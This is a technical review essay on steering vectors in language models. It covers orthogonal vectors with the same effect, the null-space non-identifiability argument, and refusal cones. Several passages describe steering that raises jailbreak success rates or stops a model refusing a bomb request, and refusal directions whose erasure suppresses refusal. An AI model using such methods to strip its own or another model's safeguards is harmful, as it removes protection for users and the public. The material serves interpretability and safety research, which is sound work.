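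A vector for medical text in Qwen 2.5 7B split into parts for cell signalling, treatments, research studies and diseases. Each part had a more consistent effect across prompts than the whole vector, although this was partly because language models selected the best parts. A vector for unsafe text also contained parts for refusing or for calling a request illegal, perhaps because a model's activations on a dangerous request include its tendency to refuse. Removing such a part clearly changed the vector's effect at the earlier of the two layers tested in each model, but made little difference at the later one.

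Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, looked for an unwanted part directly. Steering towards behaviours such as corrigibility or power-seeking can also make a model easier to jailbreak. They trained a direction r of length 1 and removed it from the steering vector:

v* = v − (r·v) r

The training favoured refusing harmful requests while limiting changes to the intended effect and refusals of harmless requests. In Qwen 2.5 14B, jailbreaks succeeded 9.0% of the time without steering, 26.8% with the original vector and 7.5% with the edited one. Removing the standard refusal direction instead gave 18.8%, so the unwanted part was not just that direction.

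Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful and useful parts of a vector are separable. But they trained r on the output, so their result doesn't show that r is a natural part of the vector. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the edited vector lowered the success rate to 15.7%, below the unsteered model's 24.5%, so the edit did more than undo the damage. The training allowed this because it rewarded extra refusals.

Both studies used contrastive directions. An SAE like Hiramatsu and colleagues' would need a large collection of trained vectors, but Li and Kasneci's method needs only one vector and some prompts. The introspection vector would be a good candidate for Li and Kasneci's method. If removing one direction restored longer answers and more honest accounts of hints while detection stayed high, the short, assertive style would be a side effect of the target sentences rather than the reason the vector works.

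## Hundreds of orthogonal vectors with the same effect

In July 2024, Jacob Goldman-Wetzler and Alex Turner found about 800 mutually orthogonal steering vectors that each make the same small chat model write code. There are several ideas about how they can all work. A later attempt to repeat the result with vectors for mathematical reasoning failed.

### Copying one vector's effect

Goldman-Wetzler and Turner used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. They found their first vector, v₀, with MELBO, which searches for vectors that have large effects on later layers. When they added v₀ at layer 8, the model answered "How can I build a bomb?" with a Python class named Bomb instead of refusing.

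They then trained further layer-8 vectors to copy this effect. Let m(v) be the residual stream at layer 16, averaged over token positions, when v is added at layer 8. Each new vector starts from the same prompt and uses gradient descent to bring m(v) as close as possible to m(v₀). After every step, the procedure makes the replacement

v → v − Σᵢ (v·uᵢ) uᵢ

where the uᵢ are v₀ and all the vectors found so far, each scaled to length 1. This removes any overlap with them, so the new vector is orthogonal to every earlier one.

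A space of 2,048 dimensions can contain at most 2,048 orthogonal vectors. The procedure produced 1,558 before the vectors shrank to zero, but many of the later ones didn't work. Most vectors up to the high 800s made the model write Python, and a few made it write other languages (the 893rd gave something like JavaScript). By about the 1,032nd, most outputs were refusals or code-free answers to the dangerous question, and by about the 1,300th nearly all were refusals. The working vectors also produced code on other types of prompt, although training used only one.

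Goldman-Wetzler and Turner measured the similarity by comparing the model's next-token probabilities at the end of the prompt under each new vector with those under v₀. The KL divergence was close to zero for about the first 700 vectors, then jumped between low and high values, and finally stayed high. This divergence covers only the first token of the answer, on the training prompt. It was also a poor guide for other behaviours. When they repeated the experiment with vectors that made the model talk like an alien species or pose a science problem, few of the new vectors had a divergence near zero, but about 800 of each kind seemed to work when Goldman-Wetzler read the outputs.

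### Longer vectors and failed averages

The original coding vector has a norm (length) of 7 because MELBO fixes the norm in advance. The copies had no such limit, and most of those that worked had norms of about 20. When Goldman-Wetzler scaled some of them down to 7, they stopped working and the model refused as usual.

The copies therefore have much less effect per unit of length. In *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, which repeats MELBO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a rough measure of useful steering peaks at one vector length and drops sharply on both sides, and longer vectors produce nonsense. A vector nearly three times as long as v₀ that still gives readable output is probably pushing in directions the model is less sensitive to.

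At first the copies did not seem to combine. The average of the first two gave code on some runs and a refusal on others, the average of the first three made the model answer the question without code, and the average of the first 20 gave a refusal. But averaging orthogonal vectors also shortens them. If n of them have length L, the squared length of their average is

(1/n²)(L² + … + L²) = L²/n

so the average of 20 vectors of length 20 has a length of only 20/√20, or 4.5. That is below 7, where the tested copies already fail on their own. When Goldman-Wetzler multiplied the averages by √n to restore their length, they made the model write code again.

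Restoring the length worked less well for the other behaviours. With the averaged alien vectors, the model kept the style but wrote less about bombs. Averages of the science-problem vectors sometimes made the model set a problem and sometimes made it comply with the request. A fourth set of vectors, which got the model to comply with requests it normally refuses, sometimes made it tell stories after averaging.

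### A small shared component

The simplest way to reconcile these vectors with a single direction for code is to suppose that each has a small component along that direction and that the rest of the vector is harmless, but this is possible only within a strict limit.

Let g be the proposed direction, scaled to length 1, and let u₁, …, uₘ be orthogonal vectors of length 1. They can serve as the first m axes of a coordinate system. In that system, the i-th coordinate of g is g·uᵢ, which is its cosine similarity with uᵢ. The squares of all its coordinates add up to 1, so

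Σᵢ (g·uᵢ)² ≤ 1

If all m cosines equal c, then mc² ≤ 1, so c is at most 1/√m. For 800 vectors that is 0.035, only 1.6 times the chance level of 0.022 in 2,048 dimensions. Some vectors can have a higher cosine with g only if others have a lower one. At most 11 can have a cosine of 0.3 or more, and at most 100 can reach 0.1. So whichever single direction someone proposes as the model's representation of code, at least 700 of the 800 vectors are almost perpendicular to it.

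The limit depends on the vectors being very nearly orthogonal. If their cosines with each other were even 0.00125 (about 0.035²), far below the chance level, then in a large enough space any number of them could have a cosine of 0.035 with g. So it matters that the procedure projects each vector after every step. Goldman-Wetzler also had the code check the cosine of every pair.

A longer vector can make up for a small cosine, because its push along g is its length times its cosine. If a vector of length L needs a push of p to produce code, its cosine must be at least p/L, and the limit becomes

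m ≤ (L/p)²

Going from length 7 to length 20 therefore raises the possible number of vectors about eightfold. For 800 vectors of length 20, p can be at most 0.7. The original would then need a cosine of only 0.1 with g to have the same component along it. This is possible, but it implies that a vector of length 0.7 along g, a tenth as long as the original, should make the model write code. If all 800 vectors have the largest possible component along g, then g is their sum scaled to length 1, so this prediction would be easy to test.

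If this account is right, about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 should also make the model write code. The cosine of a random vector with g is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 0.022, so it exceeds 0.035 about that often. The random vectors in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* had little effect, but they were only as long as trained MELBO vectors, and the copies need to be nearly three times as long. A better test would use a hundred random vectors of length 20. If none of them produced code, the shared component would be an unlikely explanation. If most did, training would have contributed little beyond the length.

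The averages already count heavily against this account. Averaging keeps the shared component, because if every vector has a push of at least p along g, so does their average:

| Vectors averaged | Length | Smallest push along g | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | p | Code |
| 2 | 14 | p | Code, a refusal or a mixture |
| 3 | 12 | p | An answer without code |
| 20 | 4.5 | p | A refusal |

The average of 20 vectors has as large a component along the direction g as the individual vectors do, and much smaller components in other directions. If those other components were harmless, the average should have worked too, but it didn't. The output also depends on the vector's length, which a push along a single direction can't explain.

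Gradient descent is also unlikely to divide g so evenly, because the loss doesn't favor leaving some of g for later vectors. If only the push along g mattered, the first new vector would take nearly all of what v₀ had left, and the next would have almost none. This would not hold if training started from long random vectors and changed them only slightly.

The rest of the vector might matter instead. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that steering depends on an axis from the current activation to one that expresses the concept, and on a plane perpendicular to that axis. The vector's component in that plane can help or hinder the concept depending on its direction, and its size affects how quickly the concept appears. This could explain why vectors with equal components along the axis have different effects,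 and it is a reason not to assume that everything off the axis has no effect.

But their axis and plane together have only three dimensions. By the same addition of squared cosines, 800 orthogonal vectors can have an average of at most 3/800, or about 0.4%, of their squared length in those dimensions. Gao and colleagues treat the rest as only weakly related to steering. The plane differs from one prompt to another, which helps explain uneven results across prompts but doesn't account for 800 orthogonal vectors having the same effect on a single prompt.

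### Many representations of one concept

Goldman-Wetzler suggested that the model might represent code redundantly. Models seem to store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Since code occurs together with many other concepts, the model might keep several orthogonal directions for it and use whichever interferes least with the other concepts present. Several of the steering vectors would then encode the concept of code.

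If this is right, more common concepts should have more vectors. The KL curves stayed low for many more of the coding vectors than the alien ones, which seemed to support this. But Goldman-Wetzler read the outputs and found about 800 vectors for each. A chat model surely needs code more often than alien speech, so the similar counts probably reflect the method or the network rather than how useful each concept is. Four sets of 800 vectors also can't all be orthogonal to each other, because that would take 3,200 dimensions and the model has 2,048. Goldman-Wetzler also doubted that redundancy would require 800 directions for code.

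The rescaled averages are a further problem for this account. When an average of 20 vectors is restored to length 20, each original vector contributes a component of length 4.5. If later layers responded separately to each of 20 representations, none should trigger a response, because each would be weaker than an original vector scaled down to length 7. Since the rescaled averages work, later layers must be combining small amounts along many directions.

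Each vector might also represent a token common in code, such as "class" or "def", and the model might plan an answer in which that token will fit. A mixture of such vectors need not represent any token, so we might expect averages to fail, but they work at full length. It's also hard to think of 800 tokens characteristic of an alien species, or of complying with a request.

### How later layers bring the vectors together

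The eight layers between 8 and 16 are nonlinear, so they can turn very different inputs into similar outputs. One reader reran the coding vectors on the prompt "How do I feed the cat?" and compared the activations at layer 16. The activations had high cosine similarities, except those from the last vectors, which often failed to produce code. Random vectors produced activations with quite low similarities.

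The vectors were trained to do this, so the convergence isn't surprising, but the test shows that it also happens on a prompt that wasn't used in training. The test doesn't show how the vectors converge, or whether the model uses the same process when it decides to write code without steering.

A short calculation suggests that the nonlinearity is essential. For a small vector v, the change at layer 16 is approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the layer-16 activations with respect to those at layer 8. Suppose v₀ is a singular vector of J, which means that JᵀJv₀ = s²v₀ for some number s. (The direction that J stretches most is one example.) Then for any v orthogonal to v₀,

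(Jv)·(Jv₀) = v·(JᵀJv₀) = s²(v·v₀) = 0

Under this approximation, a vector orthogonal to v₀ shifts layer 16's activations at right angles to the shift it is supposed to copy, so it can't reproduce any of that shift.

MELBO vectors need not be singular vectors, because J changes over the large steps MELBO takes, but the two seem to be related. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* reports that steering with singular vectors closely tracks MELBO on logit-based measures, although MELBO has a modest advantage when the model writes full answers. If v₀ is close to a singular vector, the copies must rely on effects that the linear approximation leaves out. The largest of these grow with the square of the vector's length, so they are about eight times as strong at length 20 as at 7, which fits the copies working at 20 and failing at 7.

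A toy model shows how such effects could produce the whole pattern. Suppose later layers respond to the first 800 of the 2,048 coordinates, and the model writes code if

v₁² + v₂² + … + v₈₀₀² ≥ 300

A vector of length 20 along any of these axes gives a sum of 400, which is enough. At length 7, the sum is 49. The average of 20 vectors of length 20, each along a different axis, gives a sum of 20, and scaling that average back up to length 20 brings the sum back to 400. A random vector of length 20 fails because only 800 of its 2,048 coordinates count, so its sum is usually about 156. The original vector would work at length 7 if its own coordinate counted about eight times as much as the others.

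Nobody has shown that Qwen contains anything like this sum. But unlike the shared-component explanation, the toy model predicts that subtracting one of the vectors should work as well as adding it. It also shows that hundreds of vectors can have the same effect without any of them pointing along a special direction. The effect in the toy model depends only on how far the activations move within a large subspace, and the 800 axes are just one of many sets of orthogonal vectors in it.

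### Whether the vectors are adversarial

Goldman-Wetzler's other suggestion was that the copies are adversarial, meaning that they push activations into regions they never normally reach, which happen to lead to code. The copies are long, which favours this explanation, but training did not penalise length, and adding a penalty might have produced shorter ones.

Image classifiers also have many orthogonal directions with the same effect. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) looked for small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. To find many at once, they built orthogonal changes that all have the same cosine with the gradient of the loss. They proved that the largest possible number with a cosine of at least α is 1/α², rounded down, or the number of dimensions, whichever is smaller. The limit above can therefore be reached,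 at least by constructing the vectors deliberately.

For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, they found an average of about 44 orthogonal changes per image that fooled the network, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. Random mixtures of these changes at full length fooled it 99% of the time, much as rescaled averages of coding vectors still produce code. With 44 changes, the equal cosine would be about 0.15, roughly four times the chance level for images of 784 pixels. A shared component is therefore much more plausible there than for the coding vectors.

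Goldman-Wetzler doubted that the coding vectors were adversarial because the vectors work across prompts and because the number of successes seemed to differ between behaviours. The second reason became much weaker once the counts all turned out to be near 800. The first is weaker than it seems, since adversarial directions can generalise too. Tramèr and colleagues found about 44 adversarial changes per image, and about 25 of them also fooled a second network. However, their experiment counted any wrong label as a success, while the coding vectors all lead to one particular behaviour, which could be because they were trained to copy v₀.

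Goldman-Wetzler proposed having the model write a lot of code without steering and checking whether any of the vectors are strongly present in its activations. Any that are would at least pass the test of natural activations (b). If none are, the vectors work by moving the model's activations somewhere they don't go when it writes code normally, which the fine-tune reading allows.

Even then, the original vector could still encode a concept. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found each copy by excluding v₀ and every copy found before it. Training without that restriction might usually produce a shorter and more natural vector. But the copies show that success at producing code, even on several kinds of prompt, isn't enough to identify such a vector. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion through a null-space argument.

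### Reasoning vectors that had no equal

Sinii and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect in Qwen2.5-Math-7B with their mathematics vectors at layers 14 and 15, which were among their best. At each layer, they trained two more vectors, orthogonal to the first and to each other. Accuracy fell with each additional vector.

Excluding only one or two of the model's 3,584 dimensions made the result worse. This could happen if one direction raises the reward much faster than any other. Gradient descent would then align the first vector closely with that direction, and later vectors, which must be orthogonal to the first, could align with it only weakly. Orthogonality doesn't by itself force such an early decline, because three orthogonal vectors can each have a cosine of 0.58 with the same direction.

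The two experiments trained their vectors for different things. Each copy in the coding experiment was trained to match the 2,048 numbers in m(v₀) on a single prompt, with exact feedback at every step. A vector at layer 8 could reach that target, because v₀ already had. Even the 800th copy had more than 1,200 dimensions to move in. A good match on the training prompt is therefore fairly unremarkable, and the copies' success on other prompts is more interesting.

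The reasoning vectors had no such target. They were trained to improve answers to many different problems, and the only feedback was whether the sampled answers were right. This signal is much noisier, so training may miss a second solution even if one exists. If the alternatives also need to be about three times as long, as the coding copies did, a run might end before reaching them. But the reward was also less restrictive, because a new vector could raise accuracy in any way and didn't have to reproduce what the first one did. The new vectors still did worse, which is some evidence that good directions for this task are scarce.

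The standard of success also differed, because Goldman-Wetzler and Turner asked whether an output looked like code. The first copy's output left a bracket open in a function definition, and the second's gave a class a partly Chinese name. The model is small and the outputs were random samples, so outputs produced with v₀ might contain similar mistakes. But if the copies had been scored by how often their code ran, quality might have started to fall long before the 800th vector. Accuracy on mathematics problems detects this kind of gradual decline.

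If trained steering vectors encode concepts, their direction should matter, and the scarcity of good reasoning vectors fits this. It isn't strong evidence, because a preferred direction need not be a concept. For example, the last-layer vector that mostly promotes "To" also has a clear preferred direction.

Swapping the two training methods would help separate these explanations. One experiment would train orthogonal vectors to copy the later activations caused by the layer-14 reasoning vector, then measure their accuracy. If hundreds of them kept most of the gain, the difference between the two results would come from how the vectors were trained. A second experiment would train orthogonal coding vectors by rewarding working programs on many prompts. If those got worse from the second vector onwards, it would have been possible to find 800 because the vectors only had to copy a single set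 of activations and the test of what counts as code was lenient.

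## Whether behaviour can single out one vector

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Sohan Venkatesh and Ashish Mahendran Kurapath, February 2026) defines a steering vector v as identifiable if no other vector, apart from rescaled copies of v, produces the same model outputs on every prompt and at every steering strength. It argues that no steering vector meets this standard. If the paper is right, successful steering can't show that one particular vector represents a concept, because infinitely many others would have had the same effect.

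### The null-space argument

Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations at the steering layer. For a small strength α, steering changes the logits by about αJv. Now suppose that some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect, and so do v + 2v₀, v − 5v₀ and infinitely many others.

The algebra is sound, but it needs a nonzero vector v₀ that J sends to zero, and the paper's assumptions don't guarantee that one exists. A matrix with fewer rows than columns always has such a vector, but J has far more rows than columns, because Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and the 8B model has 4,096 dimensions. For v₀ to exist, the columns of J must be linearly dependent, which would still have to be shown.

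Venkatesh and Kurapath rely instead on effective rank, the number of singular values above some threshold. A low effective rank doesn't imply a null space. If J has singular values 1 and 0.001, its effective rank is 1 at a threshold of 1%, but a vector of length 1,000 along the weak direction changes the output as much as a vector of length 1 along the strong one.

The vector v₀ must also be null for every prompt. Suppose the output depends on the first two of three coordinates for one prompt and on the last two for another. Then (0, 0, 1) is null for the first prompt and (1, 0, 0) is null for the second, but no direction is null for both. Real models have an example of this at the end of the network. Because of the final normalization, scaling up the residual stream vector leaves the logits almost exactly unchanged. The null direction there is that of the activation itself, which is different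 for every prompt.

Each token position adds another condition on v₀. In a 200-token answer, v₀ must not change any of the 200 next-token predictions, either directly or through attention to earlier tokens.

Venkatesh and Kurapath recognise that the null spaces of different prompts have to intersect. They argue that the intersection doesn't shrink because all prompts share the same active directions, but they don't measure this. They estimate that an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 57 active directions. If each prompt's 57 were unrelated to those of other prompts, 72 prompts would leave no common null direction, since 72 × 57 is more than the layer's 4,096 dimensions. Prompts surely share many active directions, so the real number of prompts would be higher, but nobody can tell how much higher without comparing active directions across prompts.

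### What the rank estimates measure

Venkatesh and Kurapath got the figure of 57 by collecting activations on 200 prompts and counting the large singular values of their covariance matrix, rather than from J. The covariance matrix shows where activations vary, not where the output is sensitive. The two can differ completely, as in Makelov and colleagues' toy network, where the silent unit never varies but has the largest output weight. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the two spaces coincide.

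The small sample also limits the rank. With one activation per prompt, a covariance matrix from 200 prompts has a rank of at most 199, so at least 95% of Llama's dimensions would count as null however the model used them. The paper's null-space fractions also don't match the ranks. It gives 94% for Llama and 86% for Qwen2.5-3B at that layer, but ranks of 57 out of 4,096 and 139 out of 2,048 correspond to 98.6% and 93.2%.

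*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) defines a more suitable quantity, the effective rank of the average of JᵀJ over many prompts. For any direction u, the average of uᵀJᵀJu is the average squared change in the logits, so it is zero only if u is null on every prompt in the sample.

Direct measurements of how perturbations travel through a model suggest that few directions matter much. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports an effective rank of 6.7 for the path from the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B to the final residual stream, and *Shaped SAEs* (2026) also finds that a small number of directions carry most of the downstream effect. The other 4,089 or so directions can still have some effect, because this version of effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the squared singular values. If the singular values were 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on,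 it would be about 5, even though every direction would have an effect. A gradual decline like this seems realistic, since *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) fits power laws to the singular values of four language models.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. Steering vectors may be impossible to identify in practice even if no direction is exactly null. With the singular values above, let v have length 1 along the strongest direction, and add a vector of length 5 along the hundredth strongest. The cosine between v and the sum is only 0.20, but to first order the added part changes the output by only 5% as much as v does, and a researcher who measures behaviour imprecisely would not notice the difference.

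### Tests on two models and five traits

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They computed contrastive directions for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness from 50 pairs of prompts each, added them at a middle layer, and scored the outputs with pretrained classifiers. They compared vectors using Cohen's d, the difference between the two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, and treated two vectors as equivalent if d was between −0.2 and 0.2.

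The main test compared outputs on 100 prompts with v alone and with v plus a random vector of length 1 perpendicular to v. Over ten random vectors, the average size of d was about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

This is a weak test because v is a difference of means that wasn't scaled to length 1. If v has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 gives a vector whose cosine with v is 0.995, so the experiment would compare v with a near copy of itself. Repeating the test at strengths up to 3 didn't fix this, because multiplying both vectors by the same number leaves the angle between them unchanged.

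A small d doesn't establish equivalence, either. For two independent sets of 100 scores, the standard error of d is about √(2/100), or 0.14, so even two identical vectors would give an average size of about 0.11. The measured values are close to that, as the paper's argument predicts. But a test this noisy would often miss a real difference of 0.2. The usual equivalence test would need at least 136 prompts to show that d lies within the limits, even if the measured d were exactly zero. (Comparing the scores prompt by prompt could reduce that number.)

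But some results exceeded the limits. With 50 random directions, the average size of d was 0.29 and 0.27 for sentiment in the two models and 0.24 for politeness in Llama. In a comparison across three sets of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts like those that produced the vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the classifiers' higher variance on these traits, but calculating d involves dividing by the standard deviation, so more variance should make d smaller.

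### Opposite vectors with the same score

Venkatesh and Kurapath compared each contrastive direction with the first principal component of the same activations, the direction along which they vary most. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but d never exceeded 0.26 in magnitude. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and d was 0.19. They describe these as two vectors "pointing in nearly opposite directions" with equivalent effects.

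The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the cosine could just as well have been 0.54. This undermines the claim of equivalence because, to first order, reversing the component reverses its effect, and both versions can match the contrastive direction only if all three effects are small. Three of the ten cosines were negative, so the researchers apparently did not choose the signs to agree with the contrastive directions. If the components steered strongly and their signs were random, the chance that all ten would steer in the intended direction would be 1 in 1,024.

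A likelier explanation is that many of these vectors barely changed the scores. Two vectors that both steer weakly will always look equivalent. Ruling this out would require a large d between each vector's outputs and the unsteered model's, as well as a small d between the two vectors' outputs.

### Changes in the logits

In a stricter test, described in an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath made the perpendicular vector as long as v. They measured the distance between the next-token logits with v alone and with both vectors, which would be close to zero if the added vector had no effect. It was between 54% and 105% of the distance that v moved the logits from their unsteered values. The perpendicular vectors therefore had a large effect on the logits, although any part of the change that was the same for every logit would not affect the next-token probabilities.

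The paper draws the opposite conclusion from a different ratio. It divides the effect of adding the perpendicular vector to v by the effect of replacing v with a random vector of the same length. The ratio was between 0.47 and 0.73, which the researchers interpret as evidence that perpendicular changes are less disruptive. But replacing v involves two changes, removing v and adding something else. If removing v moves the logits by a, adding the new vector moves them by b, and the two movements are perpendicular, the ratio is

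b / √(a² + b²)

The predicted ratio is always below 1, and it is 0.71 when a = b. Qwen's five measured ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. For formality in Llama, with a = 119.1 and b = 64.4, the formula gives 0.475, and the measured ratio was 0.47. So the ratio follows from geometry and is not evidence for or against a null space.

The logits and the trait scores lead to different conclusions because a trait score keeps very little of the information in the output. To first order, steering with v changes the average score by g·v, where g is the score's average gradient. Vectors with the same g·v therefore have the same first-order effect on the score, so in Llama v can vary along 4,095 dimensions without changing that effect. This means a single average score can't identify a vector, even when J has no null space.

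Vectors that a single score can't distinguish may still differ in the text they produce. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed 11 contrastive directions for different kinds of refusal, such as declining unsafe requests, asking for missing information and saying that a task is beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Steering with any of them gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing when the model should and refusing when it shouldn't. But some directions produced refusals based on policy, while others produced requests for clarification or softer deflections.

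### Three ways for vectors to agree

When two different vectors really do have the same effect, there are at least three possible reasons, and they have different implications for the concept reading. A small network shows all of them. Its activations have four coordinates, all starting at zero, and it computes

m = ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂)

y = m + h₃

Each of these vectors raises y by 1:

- (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) both work by raising m, so they reach one mechanism from different directions.
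- (0, 0, 1, 0) doesn't affect m, so it uses a separate mechanism.
- (1, 0, 0, 5) differs from the first vector only in an inert part.

Cosine can't separate these cases, since the first three vectors are perpendicular to each other and the last has a cosine of just 0.20 with the first. Two experiments can separate them. The first adds only the difference between two vectors. The difference between the first and last vectors has no effect when added in either direction, but the difference between the first two, (1, −1, 0, 0), raises y by 1, so those two differ in more than their inert parts. The second experiment holds m at its original value. This blocks the effect of every vector except (0, 0, 1, 0), so that vector must affect y without going through m.

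The refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues studied mostly seem to work through the same mechanism. Their circuits largely coincided, even though the cosines between the vectors were 0.10 to 0.42. Further evidence comes from the attention heads, whose value and output matrices turn a steering vector into another constant vector that the researchers read with the logit lens. In Gemma 2 2B, the trained next-token vector by itself gave fragments such as "httphttps". After the matrices of one head in layer 17 were applied to it, the top tokens included "never" and "malignant". A head in layer 16 gave words related to "forbidden" for all three vectors.

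Each head in Gemma 2 2B can pass on at most 256 of the stream's 2,304 dimensions, so its matrices have an exact null space, and very different vectors can have the same effect through it. Their effects would still differ in other heads, and some did. One head in layer 25 gave tokens about harm for the contrastive direction and the preference vector, but not for the next-token vector. The researchers chose which words to display from each list of 20, so the displayed words look cleaner than the full lists.

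Different vectors can also make a model start its answer with the same word. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes two nearly disjoint vectors that both make a model begin with a refusal phrase. About the same share of answers went on to refuse, however the model arrived at that opening. Each group had only 30 answers, which the paper notes is too few for an equivalence test.

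### Refusal cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for several refusal directions at once. They used gradient descent to find directions with two properties. Adding more of a direction should make refusal more likely, and erasing it from the activations should make refusal less likely while leaving answers to harmless prompts unchanged. They then searched for N perpendicular vectors b₁, …, b_N of length 1 such that every combination

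r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λᵢ below zero,

also has these properties. The combinations form a cone. Negative amounts are excluded because they could push against refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, although more of the directions worked poorly as the dimension increased. Larger Qwen models supported cones of higher dimension.

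A cone doesn't by itself show that refusal has several mechanisms. Suppose refusal depended on a single direction g. Five perpendicular vectors could each have a cosine of 1/√5 (about 0.45) with g, and every vector in their cone would have at least that cosine with g. Adding any vector from the cone would therefore increase refusal through g alone.

The results for erasing are harder to explain this way. If an activation lies along g, erasing one of the five vectors removes only a fifth of it. But directions from the cones control refusal both when added and when erased, which suggests more than one linear direction is involved.

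Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means and measured how strongly the activations at each layer aligned with each direction. Erasing either one changed the alignment with the other in later layers. The erasure doesn't change the other direction's component at the same layer, but later layers compute new values from what remains.

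They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if erasing either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. They added to the loss a penalty for violating this condition and searched for directions one at a time, each independent of the difference of means and of all earlier directions. They found several that still influenced refusal, though the effects weakened as the number of conditions grew. Erasing several together had a larger effect than erasing one, as expected if they contribute separately.

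This is better evidence than perpendicularity that there are several mechanisms, but the condition covers only how the directions appear in the activations at the last token of the prompt. Two directions could satisfy it and still affect the same components later, just as (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) both affect m. A direction along which activations hardly ever vary could also satisfy it trivially. The researchers partly answered the second objection by finding inputs that changed how strongly the activations expressed the first independent direction. All the directions were trained on the same target texts, which came from steering with the difference of means, so the search may have favoured a shared mechanism.

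*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that controls it reliably, with little gain from adding more. One direction was enough for refusal of unsafe requests in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B. This is compatible with a five-dimensional cone, because one direction can be enough even if others would also work. When the models were instructed to refuse everything, five directions were not enough to control refusal. Erasing all five had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's answers incoherent.

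They also report that distinct directions gave comparable control over refusal of unsafe requests. This is weaker evidence of multiple directions than the cones are, because the directions came from applying different methods to the same activation differences, and two of those methods can give nearly the same direction. One averages the differences, and the other takes their leading singular direction, which is close to the average when the differences mostly point the same way.

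### Constraints that narrow the choice

If many vectors have the same effect, a researcher can add conditions until fewer remain. The simplest condition is to require the smallest norm, which identifies a single vector in the linear case. Any vector v is the sum of a part that J maps to zero and a part perpendicular to every vector J maps to zero. The first part adds length without changing the output, so the shortest vector with the same effect as v is the second part alone.

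But the shortest vector need not encode a concept. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, it is (0, 1.6, 0.8), which works mostly through the silent unit. Choosing the shortest vector selects the direction to which the output is most sensitive, whether or not the model uses that direction. Length is still somewhat useful in practice, because most of the orthogonal coding vectors needed to be nearly three times as long as the original.

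Limits on side effects exclude vectors that change too much other behaviour. When Wollschläger and colleagues trained refusal directions with a penalty for changing answers to harmless prompts, erasing them did about 40% less damage to accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, than erasing the difference of means. But the five-dimensional cones were trained with the same penalty, so it didn't narrow the choice to one direction. A limit on side effects can also favour a less natural solution, as it did when Soligo and colleagues used one to confine harmful behaviour to medicine.

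Requiring a steering vector to have exactly one effect can make steering worse. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) fits a linear map from steering vectors to changes in the features of a sparse autoencoder. The map's pseudoinverse gives the vector that comes closest to changing the target feature and nothing else. A simpler method, which takes the direction that the map links most directly to the target feature and corrects for a general bias, scored higher than the pseudoinverse on all nine goals, including 0.543 against 0.057 for weddings. The pseudoinverse probably magnifies errors in the fitted map, because it moves far along directions whose estimated effects are small.

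Sparsity can identify concepts when the data vary in the right way, for example when most pairs of texts differ in only one concept. Suppose texts differ in language and tone, and let a and b be the corresponding directions. The vectors a + b and a − b can describe every difference between texts as well as a and b can, but steering with either one changes both language and tone. If most pairs differ in only one respect, describing such a pair takes one vector using a and b, but two using a + b and a − b, so a preference for short descriptions selects a and b. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) proves that if the method recovers the concepts up to their order and scale, it also provides a separate steering vector for each concept. If it recovers them only up to a linear mixture, each learned vector may change every concept.

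That result applies to differences between natural activations, and a trained vector may not be such a difference. Requiring the vector itself to be sparse is a much weaker condition. Cheng and colleagues set about 40% of a refusal vector's coordinates to zero at random and kept most of its effect, so many different sparse versions work.

Training on many prompts helps single out one vector because it shrinks the set of directions that are null for every prompt and penalises vectors that depend on the details of one prompt. Hundreds of vectors could copy a coding vector's effect on a single prompt, while Sinii and colleagues found no equivalent to their reasoning vectors, which they trained on many problems. This evidence is indirect, because the experiments also differed in what the vectors had to achieve. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly the set of equivalent vectors shrinks as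 the number of prompts grows.

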